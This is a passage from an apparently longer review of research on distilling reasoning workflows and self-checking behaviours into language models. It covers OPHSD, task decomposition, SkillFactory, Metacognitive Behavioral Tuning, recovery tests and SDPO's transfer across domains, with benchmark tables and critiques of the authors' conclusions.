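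The lessons and the roles both helped. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.7 per cent on MATH-500 by itself, 80.5 with lessons but only the Reasoner, 79.2 with all three roles but no lessons, and 85.1 with the lessons and all three roles. The full method used 1,631 tokens per problem, compared with 625 for the model alone.

Zhuang and colleagues kept the lessons outside the weights partly so that people could inspect them. Someone who finds a bad lesson can delete it, whereas removing it from a distilled model would take more training. The drawback is that every problem requires extra text and extra calls to the model.

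Whether the skills transfer is as open a question here as it is for distillation. The program learned its lessons from the benchmarks it was tested on, and some of them are very specific. For example, a lesson about four-term recurrences with alternating signs helps the model sum three distant terms in a sequence of that kind. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 84 to 88 per cent over five passes through the same problems, so some of the improvement could come from notes about particular problems. The researchers list lessons that carry over between tasks as a goal for future work.

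### OPHSD and its two workflows

*Training with Harnesses* distils a whole workflow, which the paper calls a harness. In on-policy harness self-distillation (OPHSD), the student attempts the problem without the workflow. A program separately runs the student through the workflow and keeps the prompt for its last stage. A frozen copy of the original model then scores the student's attempt with that prompt in its context, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's. This description follows the paper's formula, but the paper's discussion of related work describes the training signal as text that the model writes inside the workflow.

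For mathematics, the workflow is **plan, then solve**. In training, a planner sees the problem and its reference solution and writes a short sketch of the main steps. The solver, and therefore the teacher, sees the problem and the sketch. During testing, the planner works without the reference solution.

**Draft, then verify** is a workflow for classification tasks, such as choosing which of 215 criminal charges fit a case description or sorting chemical reactions into ten types. The program finds the five most similar examples in a labelled bank, and the model drafts an answer. The program then fetches five similar examples with the drafted label and five with other labels, and the model confirms or changes its answer. The teacher sees the draft and these ten examples but not the correct label, so this is a better test of teaching a procedure than the mathematics workflow, in which the plan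 comes from the solution.

All the experiments used Qwen3-8B. The table gives results for each training method's best checkpoint. LawBench is the legal test, scored by F1, which penalises both missed charges and wrongly added ones. USPTO is the chemistry test. The mathematics column gives the average chance of at least one success in eight attempts over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and a tenth of OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems.

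| Model | LawBench | USPTO | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.3 | 30.1 | – |
| Untrained, inside the workflow | 60.2 | 79.0 | – |
| GRPO | 62.4 | 90.0 | 66.6 |
| OPSD | 64.3 | 88.0 | 66.7 |
| OPHSD | 69.5 | 90.8 | 69.5 |
| OPHSD, inside the workflow | 68.4 | 83.6 | 69.1 |

The legal result is the most impressive because OPSD's teacher was given the right charges, yet its student scored 5.3 points below the student whose teacher had only a draft and some similar cases. On the chemistry test, GRPO came within a point of OPHSD without any workflow, so most of OPHSD's large gain there must come from practice with the ten labels.

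In mathematics, OPHSD's headline result is on HMMT 2025, where it scored 53.33 per cent and OPSD scored 42.50, a lead of 10.83 points. The competition has 30 problems and the researchers averaged four runs, so the lead is 13 more correct answers out of 120. OPHSD was slightly behind OPSD on both AIME competitions. Without HMMT, OPHSD averages 74.9 per cent and OPSD 74.7, so HMMT accounts for nearly all of OPHSD's overall lead.

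The untrained model's published scores, 25.6 per cent alone and 43.5 per cent inside the workflow, are for single attempts, so they aren't comparable with the trained models' scores in the table. The workflow also allowed up to 12,288 tokens over its two stages, compared with 8,192 for a direct answer, and the extra computation may explain some of the workflow's benefit.

The experiment doesn't isolate planning either, because a plan written from the solution can reveal much of that solution. In the paper's main example, the problem asks for a coefficient that is the sum of three counts. The plan lists the counts as 2, 10 and 28, so the solver only has to add them to get 40. Such a plan is closer to the outlines in PS-OPSD than to a general instruction to plan.

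The same example is supposed to show that the student learned to plan carefully. One step requires counting the ordered pairs of powers of two that add up to 10. The OPHSD student considered whether (2, 8) and (8, 2) were the same pair, decided they were different, and got the right answer in seven of eight attempts. The OPSD student counted them as one pair and was wrong all eight times.

This looks like a useful check, but the problem comes from OlympiadBench, one of the test sets, and according to the paper, the student received plan-based supervision on it. If that is accurate, the student may just have remembered the point.

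Another method in the comparison, CRISP, did distil a fixed instruction, "be concise", without showing its teacher a solution. It averaged 58.8 per cent in mathematics, the lowest of the four trained methods. But brevity isn't a technique for solving problems. A much better test would be to distil the plan-then-solve workflow with no reference solution. The untrained model gained 17.8 points when it used the workflow this way, so the teacher would probably be worth imitating, and its plans could contain only what the model had worked out for itself.

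### How far the OPHSD results generalise

The method worked with two quite different workflows, but each student was trained and tested in a single field, so none had to use a workflow's habits in a different subject. The legal student learned from one collection of cases and was tested on another. The mathematics student was trained on a general problem set and tested on competition problems. On the scale of transfer distances, these are new or harder problems of the same kind.

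The researchers also report that OPHSD's gains were largest on hard problems, which are those the original model usually failed. These gains were 22.9 points in mathematics, 33.8 in law and 90.4 in chemistry. In chemistry, the hard group contains every problem that the original model got wrong the first time, so a student with 90.8 per cent accuracy overall would be expected to gain about 90 points. The breakdown is more informative in law and mathematics, where OPHSD clearly beat OPSD and GRPO on hard problems.

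The clearest evidence that a procedure affected the student's behaviour comes from its reasoning traces. GPT-4o read 40 traces from each method at three stages of training and judged whether the student had cited a specific past case as evidence. The students had no bank of cases to consult. By the last stage, the OPHSD student cited a past case in 97.5 per cent of its legal traces and 90 per cent of its chemistry traces. The rate for GRPO and OPSD never went above 7.5 per cent.

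The researchers interpret this as the student learning the form of case-based comparison without memorising the cases. That may be right, but it is worrying that the student cites precedents that aren't in front of it and that the paper reports no check on whether they are real. In the ST-OPSD experiments, researchers treated references to an unseen solution as a fault to remove. The student also cites precedents in nearly every trace, so the results don't show that it knows when a comparison would help.

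GPT-4o also recorded whether each trace compared at least two possible labels, which is closer to verification, but the paper reports only the citation rate. The example is also relevant to advice strings, because someone who read the workflow's prompts could easily have predicted that the student would compare labels, but not necessarily that it would cite cases it couldn't see.

### Does putting the workflow back test internalisation?

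When the researchers ran the trained students inside the workflow again, accuracy fell by 1.1 points in law, 7.2 in chemistry and 0.4 in mathematics. They conclude that the students had internalised the workflow and no longer needed it.

The mathematics result fits this, since a procedure that the student already follows should be redundant. But the drop in chemistry is too large for redundancy to explain. A simpler explanation is that the student had become more accurate than the workflow. The untrained model reached 79.0 per cent using the workflow, and a student that is right 90.8 per cent of the time may lose accuracy when a program fills its prompt with misleading examples.

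This happened in one legal case, where a man died of a heart attack after a fight and the correct charge was negligent homicide. Without the workflow, the student compared this charge with intentional injury and named both. When it used the workflow, all five retrieved cases involved intentional injury, and it left out the correct charge.

The paper doesn't report running the GRPO student inside the workflow, which would help to decide between the explanations. That student never trained with the workflow, so it can't have internalised it. If it lost just as much accuracy, the drop would not be a sign of internalisation.

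*When Context Returns* offers a more general explanation. Distillation trains the student's predictions without the context but doesn't constrain its predictions when the context is present, so these can drift. The researchers tested 14 combinations of models and tasks, including mathematics with general advice to identify the type of problem and plan a strategy. Restoring the context made results worse in eight of them. In some of the others the context still helped, which suggests that the student had not fully absorbed it.

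Their remedy adds a second term to the loss that pulls the student's predictions with the context towards its predictions without it. In 12 of the 14 combinations, this reduced the share of right answers that became wrong when the context returned, and the average reduction was 7.2 points. But a model could satisfy the new term by learning to ignore the context. Whether accuracy rises, falls or stays the same when the workflow returns, that result alone can't show that the student has learned the procedure.

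*Training with Harnesses* also proposes testing a workflow before any training by removing its privileged information and seeing how much of the benefit remains. The remaining benefit should come from the procedure, which a student could in principle learn. Benefits that depend on a live web search or running code can't be distilled, because the student has no access to the results. This agrees with the averaging argument. The test is a sensible way to choose a workflow, but it can't predict whether a student will learn the procedure or find another way to the same answers.

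### Decomposition across domains

In an older experiment, *Divide-or-Conquer?*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) separated planning (breaking a question into parts) from solving (answering it) and tested both outside the training domain. They suspected that planning depends less on specialist knowledge than solving does, and so should be easier to distil. For example, a model needs to know two ages to answer "Who is older, Messi or Ronaldo?", but it can divide the question into three smaller ones without knowing either.

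The researchers distilled two skills from GPT-3.5 into separate copies of Vicuna-13B, one for writing sub-questions and the other for answering them. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and DROP, which contains questions about passages of text. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 65.1 per cent when it both wrote and answered the sub-questions. It scored 67.0 per cent when a Vicuna copy trained on GSM8K wrote them, but the score fell to 49.0 per cent when a Vicuna copy answered the sub-questions.

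They then trained students on one dataset and tested them on the other:

| Decomposer | Solver | Trained on GSM8K, tested on DROP | Trained on DROP, tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 55.73 | 65.13 |
| Untrained Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 47.13 | 62.93 |
| Distilled Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 51.05 | 63.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | Untrained Vicuna | 21.29 | 28.13 |
| GPT-3.5 | Distilled Vicuna | 7.98 | 11.30 |

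Wu and colleagues conclude that distilled decomposition generalises well and distilled solving doesn't. They are clearly right about solving, since training on one dataset made Vicuna a much worse solver on the other. Their claim about decomposition needs qualifying, because they compare the distilled decomposer with GPT-3.5, and the gain from distillation is measured against untrained Vicuna. The decomposer trained on GSM8K beat untrained Vicuna by 3.9 points on DROP, but the one trained on DROP beat it by only 0.2 on GSM8K. So the skill transferred from arithmetic to reading, but there is hardly any evidence that it transferred the other way. There was also less to gain on GSM8K, where even GPT-3.5's decompositions were worth only 2.2 points more than Vicuna's.

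The decomposer also worked with other solvers. With GPT-4 as the solver, accuracy on GSM8K was 91.5 per cent using the trained decomposer and 88.5 per cent using untrained Vicuna. The researchers then repeated the distillation with Mistral-7B. Accuracy on a set of 125 two-part questions rose from 56.8 to 60.0 per cent when they trained it only on sub-questions that had led GPT-3.5 to the right answer, but fell to 55.2 per cent without that filter.

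The separation into two models is important. When the trained decomposer had to answer the sub-questions itself, it scored 6.0 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 28.4 per cent for Vicuna without this training. Its ability to solve problems had become much worse even though it was better at dividing them. In self-distillation, one set of weights has to do both jobs, so teaching decomposition this way could easily do more harm than good. On-policy training might reduce the damage, because the student practises on its own complete attempts.

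Wu and colleagues suggested training a universal decomposer on many kinds of task, but later work has taken other approaches. Metacognitive Consolidation uses one frozen model for several separate roles, and OPHSD distils planning and solving into a single student. Neither repeats the 2024 test of whether what a model learns in one domain transfers to another.

### Learning to choose a strategy

A student might also learn several techniques and still use only one. In *SIKeD*, Adarsh, Shridhar and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B solve grade-school problems in three ways: reasoning in words, writing a short program, and answering a series of sub-questions. They trained smaller student models on the correct solutions. For each problem, a student had to name a strategy before using it.

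The large model used all three strategies, but its students tended to settle on one. SmolLM, with 1.7 billion parameters, wrote programs almost every time. Training on all three kinds of solution also brought little benefit over training on programs alone. On GSM8K, SmolLM scored 24.6 per cent with all three and 23.7 per cent with programs alone, while the 7-billion-parameter Gemma scored 70.7 per cent with all three and 71.3 per cent with programs alone.

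Each student then tried every training problem ten times with each strategy. The researchers used its correct solutions, along with some of the large model's, in the next round of training. After three rounds, SmolLM still used programs most often but also used the other strategies, and its accuracy had risen to 28.0 per cent. Gemma's accuracy reached 73.8 per cent.

In one problem, a school has 60 girls, twice as many boys, and one teacher for every five students. At first, a small Gemma model wrote a program that divided only the girls by five and got 12 teachers. In the third round, it used sub-questions, counted all 180 students, and got 36.

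It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from choosing better strategies. A student would probably improve by practising on its own correct solutions even if it never changed strategy. Adarsh and colleagues tested a similar case by favouring one strategy whenever several had worked. Gemma 7B still scored 2 to 4 points higher than after ordinary training on that strategy. To find out whether a student chooses well, researchers could make it attempt each problem with every strategy and check whether the one it picks unprompted succeeds more often than the others.

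## Experiments that train on examples of checking and retrying

SIKeD's students learned strategies from written solutions, without a teacher scoring text they wrote themselves. Researchers have tried to teach checking the same way, by fine-tuning models on traces that contain a mistake, a check that catches it and a new attempt. Because these traces are ordinary text, researchers can corrupt one part and see what the student then fails to learn. Most experiments then add reinforcement learning, which helps separate the effect of the examples from the effect of practice.

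### Wrong solutions in the right form

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) first trained two small models to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After 250 steps of reinforcement learning each, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30 per cent. Before the training, Qwen already sometimes checked its results and dropped failing approaches, while Llama rarely did either.

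To test whether this caused the gap, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions that displayed chosen behaviours: backtracking, verification, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. They fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of these solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or outperformed Qwen. When they replaced the solutions with placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at 30 to 35 per cent, so longer responses alone can't explain the improvement.

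They then kept only solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and Llama did just as well. But a Countdown solution can fail and still consist mostly of sound steps, because each trial sum may be calculated correctly and each remark that it misses the target may be true. Llama evidently didn't need to see correct final answers, but it may still have needed to see good checks. Reinforcement learning also gave it feedback on its own answers afterwards.

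When the examples showed all four behaviours, backtracking and verification became more common during that later training and the other two faded. Countdown suits trial and error, so a different task might favour different behaviours.

The examples so far all came from Countdown itself. In another experiment, Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text, chosen because it contained the four behaviours and rewritten to preserve them. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, this model did about as well as Qwen, while a control model trained on mathematical text with few such behaviours improved little. Behaviours learned from general mathematical writing therefore transferred to a number game, though the two domains are fairly similar.

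### Scrambled numbers and scrambled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged their examples much more systematically in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They took 4,618 correct mathematics traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, altered them in various ways, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version, without reinforcement learning. One version instead used a similar number of traces with wrong answers. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

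| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.2 |
| Intact | 66.3 |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of the digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Reconsideration markers removed | 63.0 |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3 |
| Two-thirds of the steps shuffled | 57.2 |
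| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

(The paper prints 56.7 for the starting model, but its four scores average 54.2.)

The table supports a weaker claim than Li and colleagues' conclusion that structure matters and content hardly does. Content matters a great deal once every digit is random, and shuffling a third of the steps did about as much harm as removing the markers. Differences of two or three points are probably noise, since removing a fifth of the markers gave a lower score than removing half of them. The difference between content and structure is clear under heavier damage. Students kept about two-thirds of the gain when 70 per cent of the digits were random, but only a quarter of it when two-thirds of the steps were out of order.

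The students trained on shuffled traces began more than 92 per cent of their responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Students whose examples contained no such words did much better. These words are therefore neither necessary for good reasoning nor evidence of it, which is another reason to distrust word counts as a measure of metacognition.

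Later work is less encouraging about whether examples of correction teach a model to correct itself. Kang and colleagues varied the share of training traces that contained a successful correction from none to all, and the student models' correction rate barely changed. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) reports that responses with more retractions and changes of direction are less accurate, though a model may change direction more often on problems it finds hard.

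### SkillFactory: examples made from the model's own attempts

Stronger models wrote the examples in both of those experiments. Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SkillFactory*, made them from the student's own text, which brings the method closer to self-distillation. In the main experiment, the raw material was 4,000 Countdown puzzles with three numbers each:

1. The model attempts each puzzle 64 times, 16 times with each of four prompts. One prompt asks for a plan first, and another asks for several candidate answers. A program marks every attempt right or wrong.
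2. The same model judges each attempt four times, without trying to fix it. The program keeps only the judgements that reach the right verdict.
3. The program joins up to nine attempts at the same puzzle, each followed by its judgement, and links them with stock phrases such as "But wait, let me think about it again." The last attempt is always correct.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on these traces and then trained it with GRPO on 1,000 new three-number puzzles, rewarding only correct answers. The model trains only on solutions it wrote itself, but the answer key determines which of its judgements are kept.

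The assembly rules require correct attempts to outnumber wrong ones in every trace, so at least half of the retries come after an answer that was already right. This could easily teach a model to retry out of habit. However, a student trained without the rules about order and proportion was far worse at stopping. It proposed 10.7 answers per four-number puzzle, compared with 2.3 for the ordinary SkillFactory student.

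They tested the trained models on Countdown with four to six numbers and on ten other tests, which involved making words from scrambled letters or from the initials of listed words, multiplying long numbers, answering common-sense questions, and solving grade-school math problems. For comparison, they trained some models with reinforcement learning alone, and others on traces from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 followed by the same reinforcement learning.

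| Model and test | Before training | GRPO only | R1 traces, then GRPO | SkillFactory, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, harder Countdown | 1.9 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harder Countdown | 14.4 | 25.7 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, harder Countdown | 23.6 | 51.1 | 59.6 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, other tasks | 26.9 | 27.0 | 32.6 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other tasks | 54.8 | 32.9 | 70.1 | 54.1 |
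| OLMo-3-7B, other tasks | 47.5 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 77.3 |

On harder Countdown puzzles, SkillFactory beat reinforcement learning (GRPO) alone by 9 to 14 points, and it matched or beat models distilled from a far more capable model. For the smallest model, though, nearly all of the lead over GRPO alone came from puzzles with four numbers, where SkillFactory scored 42.1 per cent and GRPO alone scored 18.7 per cent. On puzzles with six numbers, both scored about 14 per cent.

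The results on other tasks are harder to interpret because GRPO on Countdown badly damaged one of the models. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 80.7 to 5.7 per cent on grade-school mathematics. A fall that large looks more like a problem with how the model gives its answers than a loss of arithmetic. SkillFactory prevented most of the damage but left the model slightly below where it started, so its 21-point lead over GRPO alone reflects the damage it prevented rather than a new skill.

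OLMo provides the best evidence of transfer. Its largest leads over GRPO alone were on the scrambled-letter puzzles, where it scored 80.8 per cent compared with 48.2 on the easier version and 61.7 compared with 29.8 on the harder one. These puzzles resemble Countdown in that an answer is much easier to check than to find, so a habit of proposing, checking and retrying ought to help. The lead on common-sense questions was only 1.5 points. But Qwen2.5-7B got worse at the scrambled-letter puzzles after SkillFactory, so transfer isn't reliable even on the tasks where it is most expected.

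Removing parts of the recipe from the 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its average on the other tasks. The full recipe averaged 32.0 per cent, which fell to 23.3 per cent without the judgements between attempts. Another version replaced the fine-tuning with an instruction and examples of the format in the prompt. It did well on Countdown but averaged 25.8 per cent on the other tasks. In this case, at least, fine-tuning the model on the pattern first worked better than prompting for it.

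### How good are the checks?

Sprague and colleagues also measured how well the model checked its answers, using F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. On three-number Countdown, the model scored 0.96 at recognising right answers and 0.92 at recognising wrong ones. The corresponding scores were 0.35 and 0.81 on three-digit multiplication, and 0.34 and 0.82 on the easier scrambled-letter puzzles. The researchers take the scores for recognising wrong answers as a sign that reflection generalises.

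That is too generous, because most answers to these problems were wrong. If about 18 per cent of the proposed answers to the scrambled-letter puzzles were right, as with the model's final answers, a checker that rejected every answer would score 0.90 at recognising wrong ones. On unfamiliar tasks, the model seems to have learned to doubt its answers but not to tell which ones are wrong.

In one published example, the problem is 756 × 322, which equals 243,432. The GRPO-only model answered 249,480 without retrying. The SkillFactory model made five attempts and ended with the right answer. It correctly rejected its first three answers, but each rejection relied on faulty arithmetic. It moved on from the fourth without checking it. It accepted the fifth after adding 2,268, 15,120 and 226,800 and getting 243,432, but the correct sum is 244,188. Retrying helped here, but the checks were too unreliable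 to explain the correct result.

More time for retrying helped little outside Countdown. When the researchers made the 1.5-billion-parameter model continue past its usual limit, up to 8,192 tokens, its score on harder Countdown problems rose by 5.3 points. Its multiplication score rose by 1.3 points, and its scores on the other four kinds of task fell slightly.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B on OpenThoughts, the source of OPSD's training problems. In this experiment, some prompts included the correct answer as a hint, with an instruction not to mention it. With 1,000 examples, SkillFactory averaged 42.1 per cent on three mathematics tests and a graduate-level science test, compared with 38.0 for GRPO alone. With 10,000 examples, it averaged 40.6. A thousand examples would plausibly be enough if they mainly teach a way of working.

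### Metacognitive Behavioral Tuning

SkillFactory's traces have a simple pattern of attempts and verdicts. *Mirroring the Mind* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tried to teach a fuller routine, starting from a particular kind of failure. Qwen3 models were given questions that require combining several facts from supplied documents. To answer one of them, a model had to name the child of Caroline LeRoy's spouse. Qwen3-4B identified the spouse as Daniel Webster and found his son Fletcher, which was the right answer. Its reasoning then added a condition that wasn't in the question, that the child had to come from Webster's marriage to LeRoy, and it rejected Fletcher.

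On three question sets, Qwen3-8B had already considered the right answer in its reasoning trace before giving between 34 and 50 per cent of its wrong answers. The criterion was somewhat lenient, since the judging model accepted any mention of the right answer with some supporting reason. Kim, Han and colleagues also describe two kinds of stalling, in which the model goes over a question again after solving it or repeats the same ideas without solving it.

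Metacognitive Behavioral Tuning (MBT) trains the student on reasoning traces with five phases: understanding the question, planning, carrying out the plan while monitoring it, correcting errors, and verifying the result. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, writes the traces with the correct answer in its prompt, either from scratch (MBT-S) or by rewriting the student's own attempt (MBT-R). When the student's attempt was wrong, the larger model inserts an expression of doubt and redirects the trace to the right answer. The student may therefore learn to express doubt at points where it has no way of knowing that something is wrong.

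The students trained on one question set, HotpotQA, first with fine-tuning and then with GRPO. The table gives Qwen3-4B's results on MuSiQue, a harder set of the same kind. gpt-oss-120b also judged the answers. One control was fine-tuned on gpt-oss-120b's ordinary correct traces and then trained with the same GRPO.

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens | Responses that never finished |
|---|---|---|---|
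| None | 57.7 | 1,403 | 2 |
| None, with a prompt asking for metacognitive behaviour | 56.5 | 1,367 | 5 |
| GRPO only | 61.3 | 2,447 | 73 |
| Ordinary gpt-oss-120b traces, then GRPO | 66.6 | 5,450 | 285 |
| MBT-S | 63.4 | 485 | 0 |
| MBT-R | 63.6 | 739 | 1 |

Ordinary traces from the same model produced more accurate students on MuSiQue than the five-phase traces did, at all three student sizes. But MBT's students came within about three points while writing roughly a tenth as much, and they almost never got stuck in a loop. On another unfamiliar question set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MBT did no better than GRPO alone at this size.

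Knowing when to stop is a metacognitive skill if it depends on noticing that the work is finished. The MBT-S student's output lengths suggest that its stopping mostly doesn't depend on this. It averaged 462, 485 and 475 tokens on the three question sets, although its accuracy ranged from 63 to 90 per cent. The original model wrote more than twice as much on MuSiQue as on the easier sets. The student may have learned a fixed-length routine, which is useful for avoiding loops but doesn't adapt much to the question.

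### Students that inherit poor recovery

None of these results directly measures whether a student can get back on track after going wrong, but two tests in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2026) come closer. The recovery test takes a question the model can solve, cuts off the model's trace partway, and pastes in the beginning of its reasoning about a completely different question. The model then continues from there. The guidance test takes a question the model almost never solves and starts its trace with part of a stronger model's reasoning.

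Skill at ordinary problems did not predict recovery. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest mathematics average of the 15 models, 82.6 per cent, but recovered only 33.4 per cent of the time on questions that every model could solve. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9 per cent and recovered 98.4 per cent of the time. Guidance rarely helped. On the hard mathematics questions common to the tested models, no model succeeded more than 9.2 per cent of the time, and using a model's former teacher as its guide made no difference.

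Li and Goyal then tested whether distillation passes on poor recovery. They fine-tuned small Qwen2.5 models on correct traces from AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The three groups of students scored similarly on MATH500, but after 300 steps AM-Thinking's students were significantly worse at recovering. All the training traces were correct, so filtering for right answers hadn't removed the problem, and something in the way the teacher writes must pass it on.

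Reinforcement learning largely repaired the damage. GRPO raised recovery in AM-Thinking's students by 15 to 29 points, which closed their gap in recovery with the other students, but it raised their MATH500 accuracy by only 5 to 8 points. Further fine-tuning on traces had stopped helping by then. Li and Goyal suggest that successful traces show a model what good reasoning looks like, while reinforcement learning also exposes it to attempts that have gone wrong and rewards it for recovering from them.

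This can't be the full explanation, because AM-Thinking-32B had been trained with reinforcement learning on 54,000 problems and still recovered badly. The test also involves a sudden change of topic, which is much easier to spot than a subtle error in algebra. Part of the difficulty seems to be that models lose track of the question. When the researchers kept the opening paragraph of the original trace, where models usually restate the problem, average recovery rose above 83.5 per cent for all but two models.

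One of those two, LIMO-32B, had learned to reason from 817 carefully chosen examples. In a follow-up, smaller models trained on such small sets varied widely between checkpoints in how well they recovered, even when their MATH500 scores were similar. A model trained on a few hundred examples can therefore score well on a test without recovering reliably.

### Learning in another model's style

Fine-tuning on another model's text carries a more general risk. Researchers trained several models on other models' answers to everyday chat requests, which were largely unrelated to the later tests. The students mostly kept their scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and instruction following, but some became much worse at competition mathematics, which requires long reasoning. Answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also harmed Qwen students, so weak teachers don't fully explain the decline.

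The researchers think the student adopts an unfamiliar style of reasoning and is bad at using it. A little training on chat answers that the student had written before the change usually restored most of its mathematical ability, so the ability can't have been lost. Starting a response with some text in the student's old style also helped. By contrast, models that learned to talk like a pirate from their own pirate-style answers reasoned about as well as before. The researchers consider most of these results weak evidence individually, but the results are consistent with each other.

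It may also explain an odd result from SkillFactory's OpenThoughts experiment. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 33.5 per cent after training on 1,000 QwQ traces and then GRPO, worse than with GRPO alone. With 10,000 traces it averaged 42.5 per cent, the best result of all. A small number of examples from another model may be enough to disrupt the old style but too few for the model to use the new one well. The 1,000 SkillFactory examples, built from the model's own writing, did not cause a similar drop.

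### What practice adds

Fine-tuning on SkillFactory's examples raised accuracy in the larger models even before reinforcement learning. On harder Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 14.4 to 28.0 per cent and OLMo-3-7B from 23.6 to 37.5 per cent. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average over all the tasks fell from 27.3 to 25.5 per cent after fine-tuning, then rose to 35.7 per cent after reinforcement learning with GRPO. GRPO without the examples reached only 31.9 per cent. For this model, accuracy after fine-tuning was a poor predictor of accuracy after GRPO. On harder Countdown, the version trained on R1 traces scored 11.7 per cent before GRPO, compared with 2.8 per cent for the SkillFactory version, but scored lower than the SkillFactory version afterwards.

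The most likely explanation is that examples make a behaviour common enough to appear in some of the model's attempts, and reinforcement learning then favours the attempts where it works. Without the examples, reinforcement learning may have nothing to strengthen, as with Llama on Countdown. Examples can evidently teach the outward pattern, including the order of the steps, the habit of retrying and when to usually stop. To judge whether a particular answer is right, the model also seems to need feedback and knowledge of the subject. SkillFactory's checks were good on Countdown, where GRPO had trained them, but poor on multiplication, where checking an answer is nearly as hard as finding it.

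Like practice, on-policy self-distillation exposes the student to its own mistakes, because the student writes the attempts it trains on. But the teacher's probabilities don't indicate whether an attempt succeeded, and the teachers in Qiu and Agarwal's audit missed most of the errors they were shown. STEPS used a live teacher for 40 steps and then GRPO alone, following the same order as SkillFactory. Researchers could test which stage teaches such students to recover from errors by planting errors in their traces before and after GRPO, both in the subject they trained on and in an unfamiliar one.

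## Tests on new problems and in other domains

Most tests of self-distilled students on problems very different from their training problems use SDPO, whose teacher sees a successful attempt at the current problem or feedback on a failed one. These tests show how broadly the gains from learning from answers and feedback transfer. A few other experiments, mostly with fine-tuning, come closer to teaching a technique in one domain and testing it in another.

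### SDPO's reported gains

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO on the 131 programming problems in LiveCodeBench v6. Accuracy rose from 27.9 to 48.8 per cent, compared with 41.2 for GRPO, and SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. In shorter runs, students scored 39.9 per cent when the teacher received only program output, such as error messages, 42.6 when it received only successful attempts, and 48.3 when it received both.

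Hübotter and colleagues also trained two models on undergraduate questions in four sciences and on a tool-use task, in which the model must choose the right software call. On new questions from the same sets, SDPO averaged 70.2 per cent and GRPO 66.6. SDPO's responses were less than a third as long as GRPO's, which the researchers take as a sign of more efficient reasoning.

One of their examples suggests another reading. A multiple-choice question was about how a molecule divides between an oily liquid and water. The GRPO student wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and chose a wrong option. The SDPO student wrote 764 tokens and chose the right one. It reasoned that values for such a molecule typically lie between 2 and 3, and only one option was in that range. This is a sensible way to pass the test, but it is closer to an informed guess than a calculation.

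### New programming problems

SDPO's coding score came from problems that the student had practised. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* reran the experiment with half of the problems kept out of training. The table shows the changes in accuracy after 200 steps of this rerun, in percentage points, averaged over four runs.

| Model | SDPO, practised problems with hidden test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
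|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

Qwen3-14B also wrote fewer distinct programs for each practised problem after SDPO than after GRPO, as one would expect if it had settled on remembered solutions.

Each half contains only about 65 problems, so the two small SDPO declines amount to less than two problems each and could be due to chance. The gap between SDPO and GRPO is more convincing because both methods were tested on the same problems, and GRPO scored 5 to 13 points higher on every model. The small training set may also have been especially bad for SDPO. Kim and colleagues found that, in mathematics, SDPO hurt performance on new problems most when the training set contained the fewest problems.

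### From one science to another

The same paper tests whether SDPO's gains in science and tool use carry over to other domains. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on one domain at a time and tested each student on all five. The last two columns give the average change in the four domains the student was not trained on.

| Trained on | Before training | After SDPO | After GRPO | Change elsewhere, SDPO | Change elsewhere, GRPO |
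|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 30.5 | 52.5 | 51.0 | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 41.3 | 77.7 | 68.9 | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | 59.0 | 73.5 | 76.2 | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 59.2 | 73.1 | 72.4 | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 57.9 | 53.5 | 66.3 | +0.9 | −2.1 |

Training on any one science with SDPO lowered accuracy in other domains by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while students trained with GRPO held steady or improved slightly. Some of the drop may come from answers in the wrong format. Training on physics lowered tool-use accuracy from 57.9 to 12.5 per cent, but results varied enormously between runs, which could happen if some students had stopped writing valid software calls. Format can't explain the whole drop, because the student trained on chemistry fell from 59.0 to 36.0 per cent in materials science, where the questions have the same four-option format and guessing would score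 about 25 per cent.

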